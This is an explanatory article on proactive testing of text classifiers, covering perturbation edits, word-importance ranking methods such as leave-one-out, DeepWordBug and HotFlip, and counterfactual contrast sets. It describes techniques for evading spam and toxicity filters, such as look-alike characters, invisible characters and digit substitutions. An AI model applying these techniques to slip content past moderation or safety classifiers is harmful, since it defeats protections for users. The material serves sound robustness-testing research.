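# Finding the failures of text classifiers: perturbation tests and targeted data collection

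## Text classifiers and proactive testing

A text classifier is a program that gives a piece of text one label from a fixed list. A spam filter labels an email as spam or not spam. A sentiment classifier labels a review as positive, negative or neutral, and companies use such classifiers to follow what customers write about their products. Moderation systems rely on toxicity classifiers, which look for hate speech, abuse and harassment.

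Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on labelled texts that they kept out of its training. A classifier can do well on that test and still fail on kinds of text that the test set does not contain. In proactive testing, testers make or collect texts to find such failures before users do. They can automatically insert, delete or replace characters and words in existing texts, or ask people to write new texts of a kind that the developers specify.

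### From text to label and confidence

Most classifiers are trained on texts that people have labeled. Training adjusts the model's numerical weights until its output fits those labels as closely as possible. *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2025), gives a very simple example. The input is a short film review that complains about second-rate writing but ends enthusiastically. The program computes six numbers from the review. One is the count of words from a list of positive words, here three ("enjoyable", "great" and "nice"), and another is the count from a list of negative words, here two. Each positive word adds 2.5 to a sum and each negative word subtracts 5. With the other four numbers and a constant, the sum z comes to 0.833. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any sum to a number between 0 and 1, in this case 0.70. The classifier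 therefore labels the review positive with a confidence of 0.70, where confidence means the probability that the classifier assigns to the label it predicts.

A neural classifier does not use the word lists. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. For example, the place name "Sanitas" becomes "San" and "itas". Each token is converted to a vector, which is a list of numbers. The layers of the network then recompute each vector using the surrounding tokens, so "bank" gets different numbers next to "river" than next to "investments". *Masked Language Models*, another chapter of the same textbook, describes the last steps for BERT, a network of this type. A special token at the start of every text yields one output vector that represents the whole text. The program multiplies that vector by a table of learned weights to get one score per label.

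The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of six scores, 0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1, which become 0.05, 0.09, 0.01, 0.10, 0.74 and 0.01. The classifier chooses the fifth label, with a confidence of 0.74. This confidence depends only on how far the label's score is above the others. It doesn't guarantee that the label is right, and classifiers make some errors with very high confidence.

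Large language models can also classify text without training on labelled examples for the task. In the "zero-shot" setup that *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) describes, the developer puts an instruction and the text into a prompt, the model answers in words, and a program maps the answer to a label. If the model returns only text, the tester gets a label but no confidence score.

### What a held-out test set leaves out

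Suppose one review in a thousand is in a regional dialect, and a sentiment classifier gets every one of them wrong. A random test set of 1,000 reviews has a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of containing none of them. If it contains one, the error lowers accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point, which nobody will notice among the ordinary mistakes, even though the classifier never works for people who write in that dialect.

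Jurafsky and Martin give an extreme example of the same arithmetic. If 100 tweets in a million are about a company's pies, a classifier that labels every tweet "not about pie" is 99.99% accurate but finds none of them. The standard remedy for this is to report results for each label separately. That would not reveal the problem with the dialect, because dialect is not one of the labels.

Real test sets can contain few examples of the class a classifier is meant to detect. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, trained a compact model related to BERT to detect spam in text messages and measured an accuracy of 98.75% on 558 held-out messages. Only 71 of those were spam, and the classifier caught 66. So few messages are unlikely to cover the ways people write spam now, and even less likely to cover the ways they will write it once they know about the filter.

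If "great" in the film review is misspelled as "graet", the program finds two positive words instead of three. The sum drops to −1.667, and the label flips to negative with a confidence of 0.84. Changing "great" to "not great" hardly moves the score, because none of the six numbers represents the word "not". A test set of carefully spelled reviews would never reveal the weakness to misspellings. Neural classifiers are far less crude, but a developer learns equally little about where they fail from their accuracy on familiar text.

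### The 2018 definition

The term "proactive testing" comes from *Challenge AI's Mind* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2018), a paper from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and IBM Research. Under their definition, testers keep adding outside data to the test set during testing instead of working with a fixed set, and developers can request more data of a particular category to target corner cases they have in mind.

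The idea grew out of interviews with five developers experienced in sentiment analysis. One compared models on a public dataset, which was good enough for research, but said that for real deployment "current testing would not be enough" and wanted more varied data from other sources. Another described a bias check in which the team swapped Asian and Western names, and male and female names, to see whether the predictions changed. This is an example of a corner-case request, in which the developer already suspects a problem and needs the right texts to test for it. Such suspicions can be well founded. Jurafsky and Martin cite a 2018 study by Kiritchenko and Mohammad, who ran about 200 sentiment systems on pairs of sentences that differed only in a first name. Most systems assigned lower sentiment to the sentences with common African American names.

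Outside data, by contrast, can reveal errors that nobody suspected. A developer who reads through those errors may see a pattern, name it as a new category and request more examples, so the two parts of the definition support each other. Fu and colleagues distrusted automatic editing because the results often read unnaturally or lose their meaning, so they built Challenge.AI, a system in which paid crowd workers write the new texts. Their complaint is fair for many edits, but automatic editing serves the same purpose, so the term "proactive testing" can cover both.

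No collection can cover every possible case, because it contains only what people happened to write or thought to request. Fu and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that proactive testing evaluates a model comprehensively, on all test cases.

### Adversarial examples, corner cases and the long tail

A failing case is any text whose predicted label differs from the label that people give it. Some failing cases are made deliberately. A tester or an attacker starts with a seed text that the target classifier (the one under test) labels correctly, and makes a small edit to it, called a perturbation. If the predicted label changes but people would still give the text its old label, the edited text is an adversarial example. Whether people would keep the old label is the question of validity, and for text the answer is often unclear. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural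 Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, gives a similar definition of an adversarial example, in which the model handles the original as expected and fails on the edited version in a way specified beforehand. The practice is older than neural text classifiers. In its guide to attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces it to work on spam filters in 2004 and earlier.

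A corner case is an unusual kind of input that a developer can describe and wants tested, such as sarcasm or a review that mixes praise with complaint. The long tail is all the rare kinds of input, which together make up a notable share of use. If 200 kinds of review each account for one review in a thousand, they add up to a fifth of everything the classifier receives, and a random test set of 1,000 reviews would miss more than 70 of them entirely. A corner case is often a part of the long tail that somebody has thought of, but most of the tail consists of kinds of input that nobody has identified yet.

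Adversarial and rare inputs are easy to confuse because both cause failures that a test set does not show. "Adversarial" describes how a text came about, while "rare" describes how often texts like it arrive. If a tester swaps two letters in an ordinary restaurant review to change the classifier's label, the result is adversarial, even though misspelled restaurant reviews are common. A sincere review in an unusual dialect is rare in the data, but nobody wrote it to fool a classifier. Failures on such texts can still do considerable harm. According to Jurafsky and Martin, researchers have found that some widely used toxicity classifiers wrongly flag harmless sentences because they have features of African-American Vernacular English, or merely because they mention women, blind people or gay people. Rarity here is relative to the data, so a way of speaking that many people use every day can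 still be scarce in a training set.

This difference affects which method to choose. A search that makes small edits to standard-English reviews will not produce dialect reviews, because dialect differs from standard English in too many places at once. People writing dialect reviews are unlikely to find the one swap of two letters that changes a label.

### Access, queries and edit distance

How a tester can search for failures depends on their access to the classifier. NIST defines white-box access as full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. This helps the search because the tester can use the gradient to estimate, in one backward calculation through the network, how strongly a change to each token would affect the output. With black-box access, the tester can only submit texts and see the output, which may be a label with a confidence or just the label.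 NIST classes intermediate cases as gray-box, such as when the tester knows a model's design but not its weights. Developers who test their own classifier normally have white-box access, while a customer who rents one through a cloud service does not.

Each call to the target classifier is a query. A tester might find the most important word in a 100-word review without using gradients by deleting each word in turn, which takes 101 queries, including one for the original. According to NIST, reducing the number of queries is the main challenge in black-box work, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 per example. At 1,000 queries each, 10,000 seed texts would still take ten million queries.

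Testers also need a measure of how small an edit is. Edit distance counts the steps needed to turn one text into another. Hamming distance allows only replacements, while Levenshtein distance also allows insertions and deletions. The result depends on the unit, so changing "film" to "flim" takes two steps if the unit is characters but one if it is words. Edit distance also has little to do with meaning. For example, "The food was good" and "The food was not good" have opposite meanings but differ by one inserted word.

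### Why text is harder to perturb than images

Research on adversarial examples in neural networks began with images, where small changes are easy to make because each pixel is a number, say between 0 and 1, that a program can change by any amount. The fast gradient sign method calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the classifier's error, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that does. Hummel and colleagues tried this on a classifier for handwritten digits with an accuracy of 98.63%. The classifier recognised one 7 with a confidence of 0.9986, but after a shift of 0.15 it labelled the same image a 1 with a confidence of 0.7069. A stronger method, which repeats the step many times, reduced accuracy to 32.47% at a shift of 0.15 and to 0.41% at 0.30.

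Text cannot be changed by tiny amounts the way an image can. *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2017) attacked a character-level classifier that represents the letter "c" as a row of zeros with a single 1 in third place, and no letter lies halfway between "c" and "d". When Liang and colleagues applied the image method directly to a short description of a Suzuki motorcycle, the label changed from means of transportation to company, but the text became an unreadable run of letters. When they altered only the few characters with the largest gradients, they got phrases like "dual purboce matorcycle", with misspellings any reader would notice.

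The other obstacle is that changing a single word can change a text's meaning, for example from praise to blame, whereas changing one pixel in an image of a 7 won't make a person see a 1. Programs that search for a substitute that preserves the meaning often pick a word whose vector is close to the original's, but Roth and colleagues point out that these nearby words include opposites, such as "fast" and "slow".

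Small, readable edits could still fool the classifiers of that period. Liang and colleagues changed "film" to the common misspelling "flim" in one description of a film, and the classifier's prediction changed from film (99.6% confidence) to company (99.0%). The spam classifier tested by Hummel and colleagues was more robust. They replaced letters with digits ("netw0rk cust0mer"), added stray spaces and appended a polite closing phrase, and no spam message passed as legitimate. They conclude that vulnerability depends strongly on whether the input is an image or a text. Their experiments do not fully establish this, because the image attack used gradients to search for the worst change, while the text test applied a few preset edits to a small set of messages.

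Later tests suggest that typos affect large language models much less than they affected earlier models. In *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) shuffled the letters within nearly every word until people could barely read the text, yet many of the models still performed notably well. *JevAdvBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on a recent decision model named Jev, likewise found that the classic edits to the form of a single text barely change Jev's answers. A small classifier trained for one task is a different kind of system, so its developers cannot assume the same resistance without testing for it.

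## Insertion, deletion and replacement

Programs that perturb text use three basic edits: inserting, deleting and replacing characters, words or phrases. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026), researchers on spelling correction have long modelled misspellings with the same three edits plus transposition, which swaps two neighbouring characters. A transposition amounts to two replacements, so it doesn't need its own category here.

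### A worked example

An invented sentiment classifier shows how each edit affects a prediction. Like the program that scored a film review in the previous section, it adds up numbers and converts the sum z to a probability, but here the numbers are the weights of individual words. In "The plot is thin but the acting is truly excellent", "thin" has a weight of −1.2, "truly" +0.6 and "excellent" +1.5. All other words have a weight of 0, so the sum is 0.9 and the probability of "positive" is 0.71.

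| Edit | Edited text | z | Probability of "positive" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The plot is thin but the acting is truly excellent | 0.9 | 0.71 | positive |
| Insert "never boring" (never 0, boring −1.6) | The plot is thin but the acting is truly excellent, never boring | −0.7 | 0.33 | negative |
| Delete "truly" | The plot is thin but the acting is excellent | 0.3 | 0.57 | positive |
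| Replace "excellent" with "superb" (+0.4) | The plot is thin but the acting is truly superb | −0.2 | 0.45 | negative |

Most readers would call all four versions positive, so the insertion and the replacement both produce adversarial examples, while the deletion only lowers the confidence. The two failures have different causes. After the insertion, the classifier treats "boring" as criticism and cannot take account of "never". After the replacement, it gives "superb" too little weight, perhaps because few of its training reviews used the word.

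An edit changes the label here if it lowers z by more than 0.9. Insertion can lower z by any amount, because a tester can keep adding words with negative weights. Deletion can only remove weights already in the text. Deleting "excellent" would change the label by lowering the probability to 0.35, but it leaves "the acting is truly", which is not a sentence. Replacement changes z by the new word's weight minus the old word's, here 0.4 − 1.5 = −1.1.

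If the tester misspells "excellent" as "excelent", the classifier has no weight for the new string and counts it as 0, so the probability is again 0.35. For a classifier with a fixed vocabulary, misspelling a word therefore has the same effect as deleting it, although people can still read it.

In a linear classifier, a word adds the same amount to z in every sentence. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) showed in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* that this isn't true of neural networks, by removing words one after another. They define a word's importance as the drop in confidence in the original label when the word is removed. By this measure, "truly" has an importance of 0.71 − 0.57 = 0.14 in the example. In one question they gave a neural reading-comprehension model, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after they removed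 one other word. A tester who has measured two edits separately therefore cannot add their effects to predict the effect of making both, and has to query the classifier again.

### Which phrases to edit

Liang and colleagues, who turned "film" into "flim" in the earlier example, used all three edits against neural classifiers. Most of their examples come from a character-level network trained on DBpedia, a dataset of short encyclopedia descriptions in 14 classes, such as company, film and building. Before editing a description, they wanted to know which phrases the network associated with each class and which determined that description's label.

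With white-box access, Liang and colleagues calculated a gradient for each character of every training text and marked the characters with the largest gradients, which tend to cluster in a few words. They called words with several marked characters "hot" words, and joined neighbouring hot words into hot phrases. They then collected the hot phrases from all the training texts of a class and kept the most frequent ones. This gave them a list of phrases that the classifier associates with that class. The same calculation on a single seed text identifies the phrases that matter most to its current label.

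Black-box access provides no gradients, so they used deletion to measure how much each word mattered. They replaced one word at a time with spaces and queried the classifier on each version. The more the output differed from that for the intact text, the more the missing word mattered. Repeating this for many texts of a class again reveals the phrases typical of that class.

The tester can use the list of phrases typical of a class to choose insertions that push a text towards that class. The list of phrases that decide the seed text's label shows where an edit is likely to have the most effect, and which words to misspell or remove.

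### How Liang and colleagues made the edits

The testers inserted phrases typical of the wrong class into the seed text. A bare phrase such as "historic building" would look odd in a company description, so they often placed the phrase in a clause or sentence that fitted the subject. Some of these additions were invented facts, which can include whatever phrases the classifier associates with the target class. Invented facts also make the text false, which matters little when testing topic labels but would matter a great deal for a classifier meant to detect misinformation.

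Replacement, which they call modification, changed the phrases that supported the correct label. They used common misspellings, such as "flim" for "film", and look-alike characters, such as the digit 1 for the letter l, which kept the words legible. This didn't require a synonym dictionary. The character-level network had no dictionary either, so a familiar word with two letters swapped was a different input to it.

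To choose words for removal, they searched the influential phrases for words the text did not need, typically adjectives and adverbs. Removing "British" from one description lowered the classifier's confidence from 95.5% to 60.5% without changing the label. None of the 14 DBpedia classes concerns nationality, so a drop this large suggests that the network was using the word as evidence for something it does not establish.

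Liang and colleagues list the edits for 26 DBpedia cases. On average, a case took 2.5 insertions, 1.0 modifications and 0.6 removals, or about four edits in all, and a removal alone was enough in only one of the 26. The worked example suggests that insertions dominate because the tester can add as much evidence for another class as they like, whereas a tester who may remove only inessential words can usually take away little of the evidence for the correct class. Still, 26 cases are too few to estimate how often the method would succeed on a random sample of texts.

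### The study with 23 readers

To test whether the edits would also fool people, Liang and colleagues asked 23 readers to classify original and edited texts. The readers were right for 94.2% of the originals and 94.8% of the edited texts, so the edits had no clear effect on their accuracy. They also tried to point out what had changed, and found 12 of the 594 changes (2%).

This is good evidence that the edits did not change the topic. The 2% figure shows that readers did not find the texts suspicious, but not that the texts kept their meaning. A reader who sees only the edited version has no reason to suspect a plausible but invented sentence about a company's history, and may take a misspelling for an ordinary slip. Topic is also harder to change than sentiment, because a description of a company remains one after four small edits, whereas a single word can reverse the sentiment of a review.

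The method was also slow. Liang and colleagues needed about 15 minutes per text, so 1,000 edited texts would take 250 hours. Part of this was manual work: Shao, Liu and colleagues (2020) point out in *AdvExpander* that people wrote the inserted phrases, and they built a program to generate such additions. Later systems also automate the choice of words to replace. The part of the 2017 work that has lasted is its use of three kinds of edit, which expose different weaknesses.

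### Insertion and reliance on keywords

If adding a phrase typical of another class to a text changes a classifier's label, the classifier is probably matching keywords and ignoring the rest of the text. Classifiers can pick up such keywords from very few examples. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) inserted one actor's name into positive film reviews and another's into negative ones. With names in 0.3% of the training set, the classifier labelled about 70% of ordinary negative reviews correctly, but only 33% of those that named the actor from the positive reviews. With names in 1%, it misclassified every review that named the actor associated with the opposite opinion. An ordinary test set would not reveal this problem if it paired the actors with the same opinions as the training set.

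A tester can also look for keywords by editing them out. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) has one language model propose patterns in the training texts, such as the presence of a certain word, and write each as a small piece of code that returns true or false. Statistical tests keep the patterns that occur with a label more often than chance would explain. A language model then edits the pattern out of texts while trying to preserve their meaning, and a second model checks the result. The system measures how far the probability of the associated label falls. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 had preserved the text's label.

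They applied this to BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, both trained to detect toxic comments. Six of the ten patterns the system found contained words for demographic groups. Removing the patterns lowered the predicted probability of the associated label in both networks. Because the edits often removed several patterns at once, the measured drop is an upper limit on what any one pattern contributes. The result nonetheless fits the false alarms of toxicity classifiers described in the previous section.

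A classifier does not necessarily use every correlation in its training set, which is a reason to perturb texts and query the classifier instead of just counting words. In a dataset of sentence pairs, Ravuru and Srivastava found that the odds of the label "contradiction" were ten times as high when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no". But editing this pattern out had no reliable effect on either network.

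Some keywords are also legitimate evidence. When Ravuru and Srivastava tested sentiment classifiers on two sets of film reviews, none of the 13 patterns they could test met their criteria for a shortcut. They had expected this, since people use words like "excellent" to express approval, which is why those words go with positive labels. A classifier that ignored "excellent" would be worse. The fault in the worked example is that the classifier counts "boring" against the film even after "never".

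### Deletion and dependence on single words

Deletion measures how much a prediction depends on one word. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, removed words from film-review sentences and recorded the relative change in the log of the probability of the correct label. They compared three networks of different designs. The most accurate, with 52.6% on a five-label task, was also the most sensitive to losing sentiment words. Its average score for "greatest" was 9.5, compared with 0.7 for the least accurate network, which got 45.3%. A large effect from a deletion is therefore a fault only if the deleted word should have little bearing on the label, as with "British".

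Deleting words can also help diagnose texts that the classifier already gets wrong, because removing some words improves the prediction. Li and colleagues found that their best network did better on "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" without "bonehead", and on "i should be enjoying this" without "enjoying". In each case, a word that usually signals one sentiment was used to express the opposite one. A developer who sees a dozen such examples can start to define a corner case and request more texts for it.

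They also looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label. Checking every combination is impractical for a long text, since 100 words have about 10^30 subsets, so they trained a second program to choose the words and gave it a larger reward for removing fewer. On hotel reviews, it often chose the phrases about the aspect in question, such as the rooms or the service. For one of the two networks they tested, though, it sometimes had to delete remarks about other aspects too, which suggests this network had not learned to separate the aspects.

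Current test suites often use deletion more cautiously. The word-deletion test in *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) mainly removes words on a list of 508 fillers, such as "also" and "actually". This preserves the important part of the text, so a model that fails the test is very likely at fault. However, the test provides little information about how much a model depends on the words that carry the content.

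Feng and colleagues repeatedly removed the least important word from an input for as long as the prediction stayed the same, to see how little text a model needed. One of their tasks used the SNLI dataset, in which a classifier decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or leaves it open. In one pair, the first sentence described a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street, and the second was about two men dancing. When the second sentence was cut to the single word "dancing", the model still predicted "contradiction", with a confidence of 0.71. On average, they could cut the second sentence to 1.5 words. For pairs in which the first sentence had implied the second, people's accuracy fell from 76% to 28% when they saw the shortened versions.

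These shortened texts don't quite fit the definition of a failing case, because people can no longer give them a label to compare with the prediction. They still show a problem. If a classifier remains confident after the relevant words are deleted, its confidence does not depend on those words, and a test that checks only for changed labels would miss this.

### Replacement, spelling and synonyms

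Replacing a word with a misspelling tests whether the classifier recognises the word in an unfamiliar form. This can be difficult because a tokenizer might treat a common word as one token but break its misspelling into several fragments that rarely occur together. *perturber* (2026), a service that generates edited texts for testing, offers many such edits. Removing the apostrophe from "it's" produces "its", which is a different word. Swapping a Latin letter for a look-alike from another alphabet leaves the word looking the same but changes the character code, and therefore the tokens the model receives. The service can also insert invisible characters that split a word into extra tokens.

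Larger models cope with this better than the classifiers of 2017, though the evidence is mixed. The previous section mentioned language models that could still read words with nearly all their letters shuffled. However, *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found that typos lowered the scores of three model families in every type of task. The losses were smaller in simple classification than in reasoning, so the two findings differ less for classification alone. On a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of the Qwen models fell from around 40% to 27% at the highest rate of typos.

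Replacing a word with a synonym tests the classifier's vocabulary. If the classifier accepts "excellent" but not "superb", it has learned a word rather than the meaning the two words share. The test depends on how good the synonyms are.

*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) had a language model mark students' answers, then edited the answers with synonyms, typos, scanning errors and inserted words. Synonyms reduced the model's reliability the most. But in some of the failures examined, the synonym had changed the answer's meaning or broken its grammar, so the lower mark may have been correct.

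Insertion and replacement find different errors. Shao and colleagues compared an ordinary film-review classifier with one trained to withstand word replacement, with a mathematical guarantee for a defined set of substitutes. When a program replaced words, the ordinary classifier's accuracy fell to 0.4% and the hardened one's to 10.0%. When their own program inserted modifiers, such as "whom I interviewed" after "most people", the ordinary classifier did better, at 10.9% against 6.6%. The hardened classifier also had a simpler design and was less accurate to begin with (79.3% against 90.0%), so the comparison does not isolate the effect of its training, but it does show that passing a replacement test does not establish how a classifier will handle insertions.

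### How each edit can change the true label

Everything so far assumes that people would give the edited text the same label as the original. But insertion, replacement and deletion can each change the correct label. Inserting "not" before "truly excellent" turns praise for the acting into criticism, as does replacing "excellent" with "dreadful". The most obvious way deletion can change the label is by removing a negation, but it can also remove a detail the label depends on.

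In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) collected such edits by paying crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews, and to change the relation between paired SNLI sentences, without making unnecessary changes. One worker inserted "predictable" before "landscape and setting". Another changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. In SNLI, a picture caption about a woman washing dishes by a river left open whether "a woman washes dishes in the river while camping". Deleting "while camping" made the second sentence follow from the caption.

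A classifier should change its label on these texts, but many did not. A neural network trained on the original reviews scored 79.3% on the originals and 55.7% on the revised versions, not much better than guessing between two labels. BERT lost less accuracy on the reviews. If "not" has a weight of 0, the linear classifier in the worked example fails in the same way, because inserting "not" before "truly excellent" leaves the probability of "positive" at 0.71.

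In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) recommend that dataset builders take some of their test texts and write a group of such variants, called a contrast set, around each one. They count a classifier as consistent only if it labels every text in the group correctly. Across ten datasets, performance was up to 25% lower on the contrast sets than on the original tests. The researchers describe adversarial examples, which keep the true label, as almost the methodological opposite of contrast sets.

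So the same small edit can belong to either test, and only the true label of the edited text determines which answer counts as a failure. People can misjudge that label. In *Truth or Twist?* (2025), human judges said the label had changed in every pair in a set of edited SNLI pairs, which the researchers took as a sign that inserted keywords had swayed them. Programs have more difficulty. Gardner and colleagues note that a rule for editing a text so that its label changes usually requires a model that can already do the task. Automatic tools therefore mostly make edits that should preserve the label, while people write the texts whose label should change.

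## Choosing which word to change and what to put there

Later programs automated the slow, partly manual work of Liang and colleagues. They first rank the positions in a seed text by how much the prediction depends on them, then propose candidates for the top positions and try them on the classifier. *destroR* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on Bengali classifiers, still includes a method of this kind. It calls TextFooler, a program from 2019, a standard baseline. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) tested a new defence with TextFooler and two other programs from the same period. It noted that the toolkit that runs them offers little support for newer ones.

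### Leave-one-out scores

The simplest ranking uses the deletion measure from the previous section, known as the leave-one-out score:

I(w) = F_y(X) − F_y(X without w)

Here X is the text, y is its true label and F_y is the probability the classifier gives to y. In the invented example "The plot is thin but the acting is truly excellent", the word "excellent" scores 0.36 and "truly" 0.14. "Thin" scores −0.18 because removing it raises the probability of "positive" from 0.71 to 0.89. A tester who wants to change the classifier's prediction would start with "excellent" and keep "thin" in the text.

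For TextFooler, *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) adds a second term to this score. If removing a word changes the label, the score also includes the rise in the new label's probability. With two labels, that rise equals the drop in the original label's probability, so the score of "excellent" roughly doubles, from 0.36 to 0.71. TextFooler also skips function words such as "the" and "when", since replacing them tends to break the grammar.

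Scoring every word of a long document takes many queries. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TEXTBUGGER*, reduced the number by ranking sentences first. Their program, TextBugger, submits each sentence on its own and drops those whose label differs from the document's. It then goes through the remaining sentences in order of confidence, computing leave-one-out scores for the words in each sentence only when it reaches that sentence. For a 200-word review of ten equal sentences, this takes about 30 queries before the first edit instead of 200. The method could miss a sentence that matters only in combination with another one.

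A language model used as a classifier may not return probabilities. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) instead prompts the model to state its confidence, deletes each word in turn and ranks the words by the change in stated confidence.

### DeepWordBug's four scores

Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) proposed four scores for their program DeepWordBug in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*. The Replace-1 score is almost the same as leave-one-out, except that the program replaces the word with an "unknown" token instead of deleting it. A classifier with a fixed vocabulary uses this token for any word outside that vocabulary.

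The other scores suit recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. The Temporal Head score is the probability after the network has read up to and including the word, minus the probability one word earlier. The Temporal Tail score does the same for the end of the text, comparing the part that starts with the word to the part that starts just after it. The Combined score is Head + λ × Tail, where the tester sets the weight λ. For the invented classifier, with λ = 1, the scores are:

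| Word | Replace-1 | Temporal Head | Temporal Tail | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| thin | −0.18 | −0.27 | −0.18 | −0.45 |
| truly | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| excellent | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.67 |

All four scores rank the words in the same order here, but they can disagree in a neural network. For instance, the Head score is likely to underrate "not" in "not good" because it measures the effect of "not" before the network has seen "good".

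Gao and colleagues compared the scores on eight datasets, allowing up to 30 character edits per text. The Tail score worked best against a word-level recurrent network, lowering accuracy by an average of 68% of its original value, compared with 63% for Replace-1 and 44% for Head. Replace-1 worked best against a character-level convolutional network, with a reduction of 49%, while Head's was 11%, the same as picking positions at random. The scores based on reading order probably did worse there because a convolutional network doesn't process text from one end to the other.

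The comparison with random choice is less convincing for the recurrent network, because the random baseline may have made fewer effective edits than the other methods. Picking words at random lowered the network's accuracy by only 7% on average. News texts in one dataset averaged 41 words, and two different selections of 30 words from 41 would share about 22, so random misspellings should also have hit most of the important words. Yet they lowered accuracy on that dataset only from 90.5% to 89.3%.

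### HotFlip's gradient estimate

With white-box access, a tester can estimate the effect of every possible replacement without trying any of them. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018) did this in *HotFlip* for a character-level news classifier. Each character enters the network as a one-hot vector, a row of zeros with a single 1. Replacing character a with character b, which they call a flip, changes the entry for a from 1 to 0 and the entry for b from 0 to 1.

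The gradient gives, for each entry, the rate at which the classifier's loss J would rise if that entry rose. The loss is a measure of error that grows as the true label's probability falls. The estimated change in loss from the flip is therefore the gradient for b minus the gradient for a:

∂J/∂x(b) − ∂J/∂x(a)

Suppose the gradient at the last letter of "mood" is −0.2 for "d" and 0.9 for "P". Changing "mood" to "mooP" should then raise the loss by about 0.9 − (−0.2) = 1.1. I invented these gradients, but this change did flip the label of a real report about Soweto from World (57% confidence) to Science/Technology (95%).

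One forward and one backward pass give the estimates for every character at every position. Trying every flip on a text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 would take 200 × 69 = 13,800 queries. The estimates are inexact because they assume that the loss keeps changing at its initial rate as an input entry goes from 0 to 1, which is rarely true of a neural network. When HotFlip searches for several edits that work together, it recomputes the gradient after each one.

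Insertion and deletion need more work because they shift the rest of the word. HotFlip stores each word in a fixed number of slots, with blanks at the end, and treats both edits as a series of flips. With five slots, "film" is stored as f, i, l, m, blank. Inserting "x" after "i" gives f, i, x, l, m, which takes three flips (l to x, m to l, blank to m). Deleting "i" gives f, l, m, blank, blank, which also takes three (i to l, l to m, m to blank). The program divides the sum of the flips' estimates by √(2N), where N is the number of flips. This is the length of the vector that describes the edit, which has one −1 and one +1 for each flip. Without the division, an insertion near the start of a long word could get a high estimate just because it involves more flips.

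About 80% of HotFlip's edits were plain flips, and deletions were twice as common as insertions. It changed 4.18% of the characters on average to get a wrong label with a confidence of at least 0.5. It succeeded on more than 90% of texts even when Ebrahimi and colleagues counted only wrong labels with a confidence of at least 0.9.

### How much the ranking matters

Jin and colleagues showed that ranking matters by replacing TextFooler's ranking with a random choice of words and keeping everything else the same, including the share of words changed. With the ranking, the program lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy on film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%, but with random words accuracy fell only to 68.3%. On news topics, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 12.5% with the ranking and to 80.8% with random words.

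Gradients can be a poor guide to which words matter. In *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models*, Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn (2025) compared several ways of choosing words to change in Polish texts, using three BERT-type classifiers. They misspelled the chosen words, split them or swapped them for related ones. Words chosen by SHAP gave the highest success rate overall, while words chosen by the plain or smoothed gradient did about as well as random words. In online shop reviews, for example, the edits changed 25% of one classifier's correct predictions for words chosen by SHAP and 10% for words chosen by the plain gradient.

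Leave-one-out measures a word's effect with all the other words present, while SHAP estimates its average effect over many versions of the text, each missing a different combination of the other words. If a review contains both "superb" and "excellent", removing either one may change little because the other remains, so leave-one-out may rank both low. SHAP can assign importance to both because it also considers versions in which one of them is already missing.

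On PolBERT, one of the three classifiers, a different score matched or beat SHAP on all five datasets. Chrabąszcz and colleagues also did not include leave-one-out scores in the comparison, so their result does not show that SHAP is better than the method most programs use. A related experiment suggests that the extra queries such methods need often aren't worth it. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) compared leave-one-out with LIME in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*. LIME also queries the classifier on many versions of a text with words missing, then fits a simple linear model to the results. After trials on small samples, they preferred LIME in only 3 of 15 combinations of task and classifier, and it took many more queries.

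The Polish result is not evidence against HotFlip either. A plain gradient score measures how steeply the output changes around a word, regardless of the replacement, whereas HotFlip calculates the effect of a particular replacement and uses that to choose which word to change.

Gradients did much better at finding words that an attack program had already changed. In *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, Tuck and Verma (2025) found that ranking words by the size of the gradient located the changed words better than ranking them by attention (the weights with which the network combines its tokens) or at random. In reviews with one to six altered words, more than 80% of those words were among the top 20. This is useful for detecting an attack, but it doesn't show that gradients are good for choosing which word to change, because a word can stand out only after it has been edited.

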